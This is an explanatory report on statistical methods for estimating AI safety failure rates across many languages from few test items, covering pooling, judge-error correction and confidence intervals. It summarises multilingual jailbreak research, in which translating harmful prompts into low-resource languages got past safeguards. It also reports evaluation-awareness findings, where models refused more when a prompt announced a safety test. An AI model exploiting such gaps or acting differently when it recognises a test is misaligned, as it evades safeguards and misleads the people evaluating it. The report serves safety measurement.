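# Estimating safety failure rates for many languages from very few test items

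## Why failure rates by language rest on few test items

An AI system that refuses a harmful request in English may comply with the same request in another language. Its failure rate in a language is the share of a defined population of prompts to which it responds unsafely in that language. Developers, regulators and outside researchers want to know this rate for every language in which people use the system, but for most languages they have only a handful of test results. Survey statisticians faced a similar shortage decades ago, when governments wanted figures for counties where a national survey had reached only a few households. They developed small area estimation, a set of methods for groups with too few respondents of their own. These methods can also be applied to languages, but they can make a language with an unusually high failure rate appear to have a typical one.

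Suppose a team can pay native speakers to translate and check 400 prompts and wants to cover 40 languages, so each language gets ten prompts. Suppose also that the system's true failure rate is 10% in every language. By chance alone, about 14 languages will have no failures, and about three will have a measured failure rate of 30% or more. Some languages will then look safe and a few will look dangerous, even though the system is equally safe in all of them.

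With ten test items, a single failure moves a language's failure rate by ten percentage points, which can easily hide real differences. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a study of safety training in many languages, compared translated prompts with English ones. Where models without this extra training showed a gap, they failed 4.1 to 5.7 percentage points more often on the translations.

### What goes into a test item

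A safety test follows the same steps in any language. The tester writes or translates a harmful prompt, sends it to the AI system, records the response and has a judge (a person or an AI model) label it safe or unsafe. A test item is one prompt in one language, together with its judged response. The direct estimate of a language's failure rate is the share of its own items labeled unsafe.

These steps take little time or equipment if machines do all of them. In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, Gaikwad (2026) ran a six-language test on a consumer laptop in about two hours. A translation model turned 100 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, answered them, and an even smaller model labelled the answers. Gaikwad set aside the 25 requests for copyrighted text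 because Llama can recite English song lyrics but cannot write fluent Yoruba ones, so its harmless output there shows inability rather than caution. On the other 75 requests, Llama gave no unsafe responses in English and between five and eight in each of the other languages, for a total of 35 out of 375.

That is good evidence of a gap between English and the other five languages as a group, since a gap this large would be rare if the rates were equal (p = 0.0013). It is weak evidence about any one of the five. On the 25 Yoruba prompts from HarmBench's "contextual" category, the failure rate was 24%, with a 95% interval from 11.5% to 43.4%. The judge counted six responses as failures, and no Yoruba speaker has checked them. If the judge was wrong about two of them, the rate is 16%.

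Test items are plentiful, but competent speakers have checked few of them. A translator has to convey the harmful intent as well as the words. Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, report that translated test sets have repeatedly distorted meanings and caused labelling errors. Adapting a test to a culture takes even more work, because an English list omits harms that its writers never encountered. One study in their review describes a model that recommended toxic local products to Hausa speakers as safe.

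Labelling also needs speakers of each language. *Minionese* (2026), a multilingual safety benchmark, uses a judge model that is less reliable outside English, so it translates each response back into English before judging it. This helps the judge but adds another round of translation errors, and translation software tends to be weakest in the languages with the fewest items. Results also depend on which model is the judge. *How I Aligned Your Model* found a gap of 4.1 to 5.7 points in one set of comparisons, and a gap of 3.5 to 10.5 points when a different AI model judged the same comparisons.

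### How uneven the test sets are

Grammar tests take much less work to build because they need no judge and no harmful content, but their number of items still varies widely between languages. MultiBLiMP, a test of grammatical agreement in 101 languages, consists of 121,305 pairs of sentences, one correct and one with a single wrong ending or verb form. A program generated the pairs from texts that linguists had already annotated, so the number of items in a language depends on how much annotated text exists, which has little to do with the number of speakers. Old Russian has 4,615 items and Church Slavonic has 4,166, while Nigerian Pidgin has 26 and Gujarati, which has tens of millions of speakers, has seven.

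Chen and Jumelet (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*, ran a range of open models on this test. The test has only nine items for Tupinambá, so a difference of four sentences produced a large gap in scores. The 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 scored 44.4% and the 27-billion version scored 0.0%.

Small test sets can also shift an average over many languages. Chen and Jumelet measured how much of its above-chance accuracy on grammar tests a model loses in post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. For the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, the average loss over 24 languages with very little web text was 33.0%, but it was 43.1% without the 12 smallest test sets. The average weights every language equally, so the 26 items in Nigerian Pidgin count as much as the 4,166 in Church Slavonic.

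The 33.0% figure may still be right, because the two averages cover different languages, whose true losses may differ, and their 95% intervals overlap (21.2% to 43.7%, and 32.7% to 56.2%). For the 27-billion version, the loss barely changed in the same exercise, staying between 17.2% and 20.6%. Still, a reader who saw only one of the two figures for the smaller model would not know that it depended on a dozen tiny test sets. Dropping those sets does not help readers who want to know about the languages in them.

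### Safety by language in 2026

Lemofouet and colleagues provide the fullest recent review of the evidence, having narrowed about 1,500 records to 50 studies, all in English. Across these studies, safety training that works in English transfers poorly to low-resource languages, which have little text available for training AI models. They attribute this mainly to the small amount of training text in these languages and to a lack of examples in which native speakers mark the better of two answers. They also found fewer safety benchmarks for African languages than for the languages of other multilingual regions, so there is least evidence where the review's findings are most concerning.

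The most striking failure rate dates from 2023, when researchers who translated harmful prompts into low-resource languages got past the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-4 79% of the time, against less than 15% for high-resource languages. Rates for attacks that only translate the prompt have since fallen a long way. *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026) reports a rate above 10% for only one tested model, whereas an earlier study had measured 83.49% for GPT-3.5 in Kiswahili. Lower rates are better for users but harder to estimate. If the true failure rate is 2%, a test of ten items will show no failures about four times in five.

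Systems also differ widely. *AIR-BENCH Live* (Naphade, 2026) tested 14 models on 2,680 prompts, 670 in each of four languages, and scored each response 1 for a refusal, 0.5 for a partial or evasive answer and 0 for full compliance. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.00 only because a filter in front of each model blocked every prompt before it reached the model. Their scores therefore describe the filters, and Naphade did not measure how many harmless requests the same filters would block. The other 12 models ranged from 0.17 for Mistral Large to 0.89 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

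In this test, those 12 models scored on average 0.03 lower on all four languages together than on English. This understates the effect of language because English makes up a quarter of the combined set. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.65 in English and 0.53 overall, which implies about 0.49 in the other three languages. Two DeepSeek models scored slightly higher overall than in English. The other three languages, Spanish, Japanese and Portuguese, all have abundant text and 670 prompts each, so direct estimates already work well for them.

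### From counties to languages

Small area estimation was developed for the same problem, a sample that is large in total but small in each part. In 1979 Robert Fay and Roger Herriot of the US Census Bureau published a method for estimating incomes in small places, where the census sample included too few households for a stable estimate. They combined each place's sample estimate with a prediction based on other information about the place. The bureau still uses their model to estimate income and poverty. In 1988 statisticians used a related model to estimate the area planted with corn and soybeans in Iowa counties. Farmers' reports covered only some of the land, so the model also used data from satellite images as a covariate, a known property that helps predict an unknown one.

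*Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* (2026) treats whole countries, rather than places within one country, as the areas in an international school assessment. Statisticians call it borrowing strength when they use data on other groups to improve the estimate for one. For AI safety, languages replace counties, test items replace households, and the amount of web text in a language might replace the satellite image.

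When a tester has only a few items per language, partial pooling offers a compromise between trusting each direct estimate, noise included, and complete pooling, which gives every language the same estimate, computed from all items together, and so ignores the differences the test was meant to find. Partial pooling takes a weighted average of a language's direct estimate and a value predicted from other languages. A language with thousands of items keeps nearly its own figure, while one with seven moves most of the way to the prediction. Statisticians call this movement shrinkage. Its size depends on the sampling variance, which is how much the direct estimate would vary if the tester drew different items, and on the between-language variance, which is how much the true failure rates differ from language to language. If languages differ a great deal, the others predict any one of them poorly,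 and the estimate should stay closer to its own data.

### Bias, variance and coverage

Whether pooling helps depends on what counts as a good estimate. If a language has a true failure rate of 20% and is tested on ten items, the direct estimate will average 20% over many fresh draws of ten. It therefore has no bias, which is the gap between an estimate's average and the truth. But single estimates will vary, with a standard deviation of 12.6 percentage points. Mean squared error, the average squared distance from the truth, equals the squared bias plus the variance (the square of the standard deviation). Its square root gives a typical error in percentage points.

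Now suppose the rate over all languages together is 10%, and the tester has enough items in total to know it almost exactly. Complete pooling then gives 10% every time. A simple form of partial pooling gives the midpoint between 10% and the direct estimate. The table compares the three estimates for this language and for a much less safe one.

| Estimate from ten items | Bias, true rate 20% | Typical error, true rate 20% | Bias, true rate 50% | Typical error, true rate 50% |
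|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct estimate | 0 | 12.6 | 0 | 15.8 |
| Complete pooling | −10 | 10.0 | −40 | 40.0 |
| Midpoint | −5 | 8.1 | −20 | 21.5 |

For the language at 20%, the midpoint is more accurate than the direct estimate because it halves the scatter and adds only a modest bias. For the language at 50%, the midpoint is less accurate, giving 30% on average. If most languages resemble the first, partial pooling will reduce the average error but still understate the failure rate of the one language that most needs attention.

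An interval gives a range of plausible values instead of a single figure. Two failures in ten items give a direct estimate of 20% and, by one standard method, a 95% interval from about 6% to 51%. A method's coverage is how often its intervals contain the true value, which should be about 95% of the time for 95% intervals. A narrow interval is not useful if it misses the true value. For example, a tight interval around the completely pooled estimate of 10% would miss the true rate of both languages in the table every time.

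### Published uses on AI systems

Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues (2024) applied these methods to the accuracy of language models in *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations*, estimating how often models answer correctly on each topic within larger question sets. They drew small samples 1,000 times and compared the estimates with accuracy on the full data, which stood in for the truth. On multiple-choice questions, partial pooling had a mean squared error about 30% lower than direct estimates. Its intervals were about 20% narrower, and most had coverage of at least 90%, slightly below the intended 95%. On one text-generation benchmark, however, the direct estimates were more precise. These results are also averages over topics, so they don't show how accurate the method is for an unusual topic.

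*DEPART* (Uppadhyay, Kodali and colleagues, 2026) addresses differences between languages more directly. It fits a hierarchical model to the accuracy of seven language models on 15 benchmarks in up to 63 languages. The hierarchical model treats each language's effect on accuracy as a draw from a distribution estimated from the data. Languages typically deviated from the average by 7.8 accuracy points on understanding tasks and 8.8 on reasoning tasks. Features such as script, language family and resource level accounted for 79% of the variance between languages on understanding and 92% on reasoning. This suggests that a language's properties may help predict its results, but none of the benchmarks tests safety. Refusals may follow other patterns. Naphade found that Qwen3-235B, a model built to be multilingual, lost 0.07 when prompts in other languages were added to the English ones, more than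 most models in the test.

*Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) uses a hierarchical model to account for the tendency of similar prompts to produce similar results. The closest published analysis of safety by language appears to be *Same Model, Different Weakness* (2026), which models whether each attack on an AI system succeeds. Its predictors include the system, the language and the type of attack. It treats language as a fixed effect, so each language group gets its own coefficient. Because the model does not estimate a common distribution for these language effects, the other groups' effects do not help to estimate the effect for a group with few items.

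## Defining a failure and measuring it alike in every language

Every method for combining data across languages starts from a count of unsafe responses in each language. These counts are comparable only if the prompts come from the same kind of population and "unsafe" means the same thing in every language. Errors in either condition are harder to fix than the random error in small samples, because adding items or languages does not remove them.

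### Which prompts the rate covers

The tester first has to choose the population of prompts. A common choice is a list of English prompts translated into each language. This keeps the content fixed, so a difference in failure rates between two languages comes from the AI system or the translation. Local writers can add prompts about harms that an English list omits, but their prompts then differ between languages in difficulty as well as wording.

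In *TukaBench*, Akinode, Li and colleagues (2026) tried both approaches in English and seven African languages. They had native speakers correct machine translations of 100 harmful prompts from a public English list. They also moved these prompts into African settings, for example by changing a request about cheating in online exams to one about school exams in Uganda. Writers in Nigeria who had not seen the original list wrote another 343 prompts. The table gives failure rates for Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, based on an AI judge's labels.

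| Language | Translated English prompts | Same prompts in an African setting | Prompts written in Nigeria |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2.0% | 17.0% | 22.7% |
| Amharic | 8.0% | 15.0% | 14.9% |
| Swahili | 11.0% | 32.0% | 27.7% |
| Yoruba | 58.0% | 56.0% | 40.2% |

On translated prompts, the failure rate in Yoruba is 56 percentage points higher than in English. On prompts written in Nigeria, the gap is 17.5 points, and Amharic looks safer than English. The average rate over all eight languages is almost the same for the two sets of prompts, 28.4% and 28.8%, but the standard deviation between languages is about 20 points for translated prompts and 8 for local ones. A between-language variance estimated from translated prompts would therefore be badly wrong for local prompts, and so would the amount of shrinkage based on it.

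The researchers removed any Nigerian prompt that GPT-5.2 refused easily, so the remaining list is harder and is not a sample of everyday requests.

*BABELSAFE* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extracted safety rules from 17 regional regulatory sources and generated prompts directly in each of 13 language settings, rather than translating them. The failure rate on these prompts shows how often a system breaks local rules, but a difference between two languages may reflect different rules. Even with written rules, speakers of each language agreed with the final labels only 81.6% of the time on average.

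Most readers of a safety test care about real use, but none of these lists is a sample of it. An AI system may also behave differently when it recognises a test. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (Garg, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) tested four open models on 199 harmful prompts in English and five Indian languages, with and without a note announcing a formal safety evaluation. The note raised refusals by 10.6 percentage points in English and by an average of 14.4 points in the Indian languages. Without the note, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B failed to refuse 19.1% of the prompts in English and 36.2% in Kannada. The note cut these rates to 8.5% and 11.1%, shrinking the gap from 17 points to less than three. Few tests include such an explicit announcement, so the usual distortion is probably smaller, but it still hides differences between languages.

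Testers can reasonably use translated prompts to check whether a system treats languages alike, or local prompts to find out what harm its users may meet. They should not pool translated prompts in one language with local prompts in another as if both measured the same rate.

### Replies that are neither refusals nor harmful answers

A model that misunderstands a prompt may answer a different question or produce gibberish. A judge with only two labels will usually call such a reply safe, because nobody could use it to do harm. Akinode and colleagues gave their judges three labels: refused, jailbroken (the reply does what the harmful prompt asked) and deflected (the reply neither helps nor refuses, usually because the model misunderstood the prompt).

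The effect is clearest in their human check, where three native speakers per language labelled responses from five models to the same 50 prompts and the majority decided each label. Amharic looks safer than Swahili by the share of all responses that were jailbroken (21.6% against 29.2%), but less safe when deflections are excluded (59% against 32%). The models deflected 63.2% of the Amharic prompts and refused 15.2%, while in Swahili they deflected 9.2% and refused 61.6%.

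Models also deflect harmless prompts, which points to poor comprehension rather than caution. GPT-4o deflected 39% of harmless Amharic prompts and 13% of harmless English ones. Safety that depends on poor comprehension may not last. Between Grok 3 and Grok 4.3, deflection on the locally written Amharic prompts fell from 50% to 27% and the failure rate rose from 13.1% to 18.4%, as the newer model understood and carried out more of the requests.

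Other researchers have met the same problem. *AFRIGUARD* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) calls it "incidental non-assistance" and found it often in ten African languages. Llama 3.1 8B scored 74.1 out of 100 for the linguistic quality of its replies in English and 8.4 in the African languages. *IndicSafeEval* (Mondal, Mamta and colleagues, 2026) tested a model trained mainly on Hindi and English. Persuasive harmful prompts succeeded 68.3% of the time in Hindi and 23.2% in Punjabi, and the paper warns against attributing the lower rate to better safety training.

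Dropping the incoherent replies creates a different problem, because the rate then depends heavily on which replies the judge counts as incoherent. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), GPT-4o labelled 129 of 311 Swahili responses unsafe and 94 invalid, which gives a failure rate of 41% over all responses or 59% over the valid ones. A second AI judge, looking at nearly the same responses, called only 71 invalid. Neither judge called any English response invalid.

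It is better to keep all prompts in the denominator and report the deflected share beside the failure rate. Anyone who pools the results also needs the deflected share, because a language with a low failure rate and 60% deflection would otherwise lower the predicted failure rate for every language that resembles it, including those in which the system understands prompts well.

### The joint testing exercise

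*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, January 2026) describes the largest attempt by governments to measure safety the same way across languages. Members of an international network of AI safety institutes and similar public bodies tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B), in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. Singapore led the work, with Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom. Both models were old by publication, so the exercise is now more useful for its methods than for its scores.

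The institutes translated over 6,000 prompts for the exercise, by hand or by correcting machine translations. The full English set had 699 prompts about privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking (here, tricks to make a model ignore its instructions), with some harmless prompts mixed in. Singapore ran the prompts once in each language, after repeat runs in English and Japanese had given consistent results. An AI judge and human annotators marked each response as acceptable or not, and the human label prevailed when they disagreed.

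The mean acceptability rate was 85.1% for one model and 73.7% for the other; the report does not identify which model had which rate. Other languages mostly scored lower than English, but within roughly 10 to 15 points of it. Acceptability was lowest for jailbreaking prompts, at around 50% in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili for at least one model. On privacy, English scored lower than several other languages.

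These averages depend on the mix of prompts. Both models' overall results in French differed from English by about one point, but they did 6 to 8 points better in French on one set of privacy prompts and 8 to 10 points worse on jailbreaking. The Cantonese and Farsi teams translated only part of the material and left out the jailbreaking prompts, so their overall rates cover an easier set of prompts. The only Telugu annotator marked some replies safe because they were too garbled to read. One model answered over 75% of the Telugu prompts in English, so its "Telugu" rate largely describes English replies.

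Translation changed the meaning of some prompts. A request to "forge" handwriting became a request to "copy" it in Malay, and a system that complies with the Malay version has done little wrong. The Farsi team translated into formal Farsi, although people may well write to a chatbot in everyday Farsi, which is very different. The Telugu prompts about private information were translated from Japanese through English, so a mistake in the English would also affect any other language translated from it. Automatic quality scores offer limited protection against such problems. Garg and colleagues scored nearly all their translations with an automatic tool, but they note that it measures accuracy and fluency and does not measure whether a harmful request is still harmful.

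The AI judge disagreed with the human annotators in 18.9% of cases in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. The rate also exceeded 5% in Farsi, French and Korean. The most common cause was a response that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information, which the judge often accepted. The human labels also had weaknesses. Most languages had few annotators, the Japanese annotators could see the judge's verdict, and four Korean reviewers disagreed with one another in several cases. French and English annotators sometimes gave opposite labels to replies with much the same content, which creates an apparent difference between the languages even though the system responded similarly in both.

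### Judge errors differ between languages

The evidence suggests that a judge often makes more errors in some languages than in others, which can change how the languages rank by failure rate. Equal errors would at least preserve the ranking. In the human check by Akinode and colleagues, GPT-4.1 agreed with native speakers on 79.8% of Swahili responses and 57.0% of Amharic ones. The gap was smaller for Gemini 3.5, a newer judge, which agreed on 75.3% in Swahili and 62.6% in Amharic, but part of the narrowing came from its lower agreement in Swahili.

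Researchers often report agreement as Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. *IndicSafe* (2026) reports an average kappa of 0.63 across languages, from 3,000 responses that people labelled as safe, unsafe, refusal or ambiguous. An average can hide large differences between languages. Garg and colleagues found kappas of 0.85 to 0.91 between their main AI judge and native speakers in four Indian languages, but only 0.56 in Telugu. In all 68 Telugu disagreements, the judge labelled the response a refusal and the native speaker labelled it compliance, an error that hides a safety failure when the prompt is harmful.

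Just four prompts caused 46 of the 68. The reviewer checked 320 labels, but these came from only 16 prompts, each put to four models under five conditions. Without the four troublesome prompts, agreement would have been 91%, close to the other languages. So the drop may say more about a few translations than about Telugu, and 16 prompts cannot settle it. (Repeated prompts also link the results of different languages, which later modelling has to allow for.)

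A second AI judge, GPT-6 Luna, agreed with the main judge in Telugu with a kappa of 0.88, as high as in the other languages, so comparing them gave no sign of a problem. Either the two judges share a blind spot or the one native reviewer was unusually strict, and only another native speaker could tell which.

Judges are reliable in some comparisons. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.86 for unsafe compliance on 185 responses to prompts in English, Chinese and a mixture of languages, with stable reliability across them. Chinese has abundant text, however, so this result is weak evidence that judges are reliable in Amharic.

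### Correcting a rate for judge error

If testers know how often a judge errs, they can undo the average effect. They need two figures for each language. Sensitivity is the share of truly unsafe responses that the judge labels unsafe, and specificity is the share of truly safe responses that it labels safe. Let p be the true failure rate and q the share of all responses that the judge labels unsafe. The judge's unsafe labels consist of failures it caught and false alarms on safe responses:

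q = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

Collecting the terms in p gives

q = p × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

and solving for p gives

p = (q + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply it to AI judges. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it in the same way. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) states it for failure rates and adds the condition that the judge beats random guessing, because otherwise the denominator is zero or negative.

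Suppose the true failure rate is 20% in two languages. In the first, the judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.98. It catches 18 of the 20 percentage points and adds 1.6 points of false alarms, so the measured rate is 19.6%. In the second, sensitivity is 0.60 and specificity is 0.95. The judge catches 12 points and adds 4, so the measured rate is 16.0%. The judge's errors make two equal failure rates look different. The formula returns both to 20% (0.176 / 0.88 for the first and 0.11 / 0.55 for the second).

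A poor judge also makes failure rates look more similar across languages than they are. With the weaker judge, a language with a true rate of 5% measures 7.8% and one with a true rate of 50% measures 32.5%. The judge's errors multiply every difference between languages by 0.55, so a gap of 45 points shrinks to about 25. Software that estimates the between-language variance from such labels will underestimate it and shrink the estimates too much.

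### What the correction costs

Dividing by 0.55 restores the differences between languages, but it magnifies chance variation just as much. Sensitivity and specificity are themselves estimates, from responses that a person has checked. Lee and colleagues give an approximate variance with a term for each source of uncertainty. For n test items, and a check of m₁ unsafe and m₀ safe responses, it is

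[q(1 − q)/n + p² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/m₁ + (1 − p)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/m₀] / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)²

The table applies this to the two judges above, with 200 test items and a true rate of 20%. The last column assumes that a native speaker has checked 30 unsafe and 30 safe responses.

| Judge | Measured rate, 95% margin | Corrected rate, judge's accuracy known | Corrected rate, accuracy estimated from 60 labels |
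|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity 0.90, specificity 0.98 | 19.6% ± 5.5 | 20% ± 6.3 | 20% ± 8.1 |
| Sensitivity 0.60, specificity 0.95 | 16.0% ± 5.1 | 20% ± 9.2 | 20% ± 16.0 |

The uncorrected intervals are narrower only because they leave out the judge's errors. A native speaker who labelled 60 randomly chosen responses, without a judge, would estimate the rate to within about 10 points, which is more precise than using the same labour to correct the weak judge. Lee and colleagues work out which combinations of accuracy and failure rate make a judge worthwhile. In one example, with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, it takes about 200 human labels to bring the full width of the interval below 10 points, even with unlimited test items.

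When failures are rare, most of the uncertainty about the judge comes from its false alarms, because nearly all responses are safe and even a small error rate on them produces many false alarms. In the weak judge's row, the specificity term is about three times the sensitivity term. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with a pilot of about ten labels of each type, then adding labels of whichever type would shorten the interval most.

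With only ten items in a language, the correction is almost unusable. The corrected rate is −9% if the weaker judge labels none of them unsafe, 9% if it labels one, and 27% if it labels two. Testers usually replace negative values with zero, which makes the result look more plausible but adds no information.

Measuring the judge's accuracy once and reusing it for every language would save work, but it can bias the results. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) examines this approach for comparisons between AI models rather than languages, but the algebra is the same. If the judge's accuracy differs between the models or languages being compared, reusing one measurement introduces a bias, and the division in the correction formula magnifies it. In a test on biology questions, the reused correction ranked the worse model above the better one with high confidence.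 In simulations with a large mismatch in accuracy, the corrected comparison was further from the truth than the one based on the judge's raw labels.

The Japanese results of the joint exercise show the same danger on safety data. On 400 prompts, human annotators found 81 unacceptable responses from one model, of which the judge caught 41. For the other model they found 30, and the judge caught 11. The judge raised no false alarms for either model, so it measured failure rates of 10.3% and 2.8%, compared with the annotators' 20.3% and 7.5%. If the testers had measured the judge's sensitivity only on the first model (51%) and used it to correct the second model's rate, they would have got 5.4% instead of 7.5%. Using the second model's sensitivity to correct the first model's rate would have given 28.0% instead of 20.3%. With only 30 unacceptable responses, the second sensitivity could be anywhere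 from about 22% to 54%, so the judge may be equally poor on both models, and a correction borrowed from one model can be wrong for the other through chance alone.

### Combining a few human labels with many judge labels

Prediction-powered inference avoids estimating sensitivity and specificity. It starts from the human labels and uses the judge only to adjust them. A native speaker labels a random sample of the responses in a language, and the judge labels both that sample and a much larger set. Fiedler writes the version known as PPI++ in a form that amounts to

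estimate = human rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate in the large set − judge's rate in the sample)

Suppose a Hausa speaker labels 50 responses and finds 10 unsafe, or 20%. The judge labels 7 of the same 50 unsafe (14%), and 16% of a further 1,000. The sample was apparently a little safer than average, so the estimate should rise. The method multiplies the 2-point difference between the judge's two rates by a weight λ, which is near 1 for an excellent judge and near 0 for a useless one, and is set from the data to minimize the estimate's variance. If λ is 0.65, the estimate rises by 1.3 points, to 21.3%. If the judge is consistently too lenient, it is too lenient in both the sample and the large set, so the error cancels when one rate is subtracted from the other.

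The gain depends on how closely the judge tracks the human labels. At a true rate of 20% and with unlimited judge labels, the stronger judge from the earlier example makes 50 human labels as informative as about 230, and the weaker one makes them as informative as about 78. The weaker judge's gain is modest, but it avoids the case where the correction did worse than the human labels alone. In Fiedler's simulations, PPI++ intervals stayed close to their intended 95% coverage as the judge got worse, while those from the reused correction did not.

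Prediction-powered inference needs human labels from the language and system under test. A speaker has to draw the responses at random, because picking the doubtful ones would stop the judge's errors from cancelling out. Lee and colleagues show that the estimates become biased when the human-labelled sample differs from the test set, for instance by containing more failures. The older correction remains valid despite such a difference, provided that the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Hausa labels therefore cannot replace Yoruba labels in prediction-powered inference. They can do so in the older correction only if the judge is equally accurate in both languages, and checking that also requires Yoruba labels.

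The method also helps only when there are many judged responses. If a language has only ten prompts, a speaker can label all ten responses, and the judge adds no information. Money is rarely the main obstacle. Akinode and colleagues paid $0.50 to translate or correct a prompt and $0.20 to label a response, so 50 new prompts with one labelled response each would cost $35. They left out the African languages with the least text because they could not count on finding and checking annotators.

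### Pooling and shared errors

Partial pooling reduces errors that vary randomly between languages, because they tend to cancel in an average, but it does not reduce an error that all the languages share. If 40 languages have ten items each and a true failure rate of 20%, and the weaker judge scores them all, the measured rate will average 16%. The interval from one language's ten items is so wide that it will usually still include 20%, but the pooled interval from all 400 items runs from about 12.4% to 19.6% and excludes it. With 100 items per language, the pooled interval would shrink to about 15% to 17%. A softened English source text, a judge that passes any reply containing a warning, or a system that recognises the test would have the same effect.

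Errors that follow resource level are harder to notice, because they can look like a real pattern in a model's estimates. Suppose high-resource languages have a true failure rate of 16% and the stronger judge, while low-resource languages have a true rate of 20% and the weaker one. The measured rates are 16.1% and 16.0%. A hierarchical model that uses web text as a covariate would estimate that resource level has almost no effect on safety, and each further language tested in the same way would narrow the uncertainty around that wrong estimate.

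## Estimating one language from its own results

A direct estimate needs an interval, because seven failures in 75 prompts could come from a true failure rate of 5% or 18%. The formula in most textbooks gives intervals that are too narrow when there are few items or few failures, both of which are common in safety tests. Better formulas are just as easy to use.

### The textbook interval

Suppose a tester draws n prompts at random from the defined population, and each has probability p of producing a failure, independently of the others. The number of failures, x, then follows the binomial distribution:

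P(x failures) = [n! / (x! (n − x)!)] × pˣ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˣ

The direct estimate is p̂ = x/n, and its sampling variance is p(1 − p)/n.

Repeated responses to the same prompt break the assumption of independence. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) collected 20 responses per prompt from Llama 3.1 8B and found that a single response matched the majority label 92.5% of the time. Sending each of ten prompts 20 times therefore gives steadier labels, but the sample is still only ten prompts. For a fixed budget, it is usually better to collect one response to each of many prompts.

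The textbook interval, which statisticians call the Wald interval, is

p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

The standard 95% confidence interval, called the Wald interval, relies on the central limit theorem, which says that the average of many independent results is approximately normally distributed (bell-shaped). If a ten-item test finds no failures, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval runs from 0% to 0%, as if ten safe responses had proved that the system never fails. When the true failure rate is 10%, this happens in 35% of ten-item tests, and the interval contains the true rate only 65% of the time. When the true rate is 2%, the interval contains it only 18% of the time.

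Adding items does not reliably fix this. *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) calculates that, at a true rate of 0.5%, exact coverage climbs to 94.5% with 591 items and drops to 79.2% with 592. The drop occurs because the number of failures must be a whole number, and one more item can push the interval for a common count just below the true rate. The paper also finds that coverage can be as low as 87.5% even in very large samples that meet the textbook condition for using the formula, which is that the test should produce at least five failures and five non-failures.

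### Three better intervals

The Wilson interval fixes the main fault of the Wald interval, which uses the estimated rate to work out its own margin of error. It instead tries every possible true rate p and keeps those for which the observed p̂ lies within 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error calculated from p. With z = 1.96, solving the resulting quadratic equation gives

[x + z²/2 ± z × √(x(n − x)/n + z²/4)] / (n + z²)

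For two failures in ten items, the interval is (3.92 ± 3.14) / 13.84, or about 6% to 51%. With no failures in n items, the lower limit is zero and the upper limit is 3.84 / (n + 3.84), so the interval still has a sensible width.

The Clopper-Pearson interval uses the binomial probabilities directly. Its lower limit is the rate at which x or more failures would occur only 2.5% of the time, and its upper limit is the rate at which x or fewer would. In software, these are values of the beta distribution, a family of distributions over numbers between 0 and 1:

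lower limit = 2.5% point of Beta(x, n − x + 1)

upper limit = 97.5% point of Beta(x + 1, n − x)

If x is zero, the lower limit is zero.

The Jeffreys interval is Bayesian, so it starts from a prior, a distribution that describes the failure rate before the test, and updates it with the results. The Jeffreys prior, Beta(½, ½), has about as much influence as one extra item, half a failure and half a safe response. The interval runs from the 2.5% point to the 97.5% point of Beta(x + ½, n − x + ½), with the lower limit set to zero if there are no failures.

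| Failures in ten items | Wald | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson | Jeffreys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 27.8% | 0% to 30.8% | 0% to 21.7% |
| 1 | −8.6% to 28.6% | 1.8% to 40.4% | 0.3% to 44.5% | 1.1% to 38.1% |
| 2 | −4.8% to 44.8% | 5.7% to 51.0% | 2.5% to 55.6% | 4.4% to 50.3% |
| 3 | 1.6% to 58.4% | 10.8% to 60.3% | 6.7% to 65.2% | 9.3% to 60.6% |

For up to about 40 items, Brown and colleagues recommend either the Wilson or the Jeffreys interval. Wilson is the easier default because it needs only a calculator. The Clopper-Pearson interval guarantees at least 95% coverage at every true rate, but it is usually wider than necessary. Brown and colleagues call it "wastefully conservative" for ordinary use, though a regulator who needs a guaranteed upper limit may accept the extra width.

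Both recommended intervals can be unreliable for failure rates near zero, which are common in safety testing. The Jeffreys upper limit is too low when there are no failures. If the true rate is 22%, about 8% of ten-item tests will show no failures, and the interval will exclude the true rate in all of them. Brown and colleagues replace that limit with the Clopper-Pearson one. After a single failure, the Wilson lower limit can be slightly too high, which cuts the interval's coverage to about 84% at some very low true rates. But this error makes a safe language look worse, which does less harm than hiding an unsafe one.

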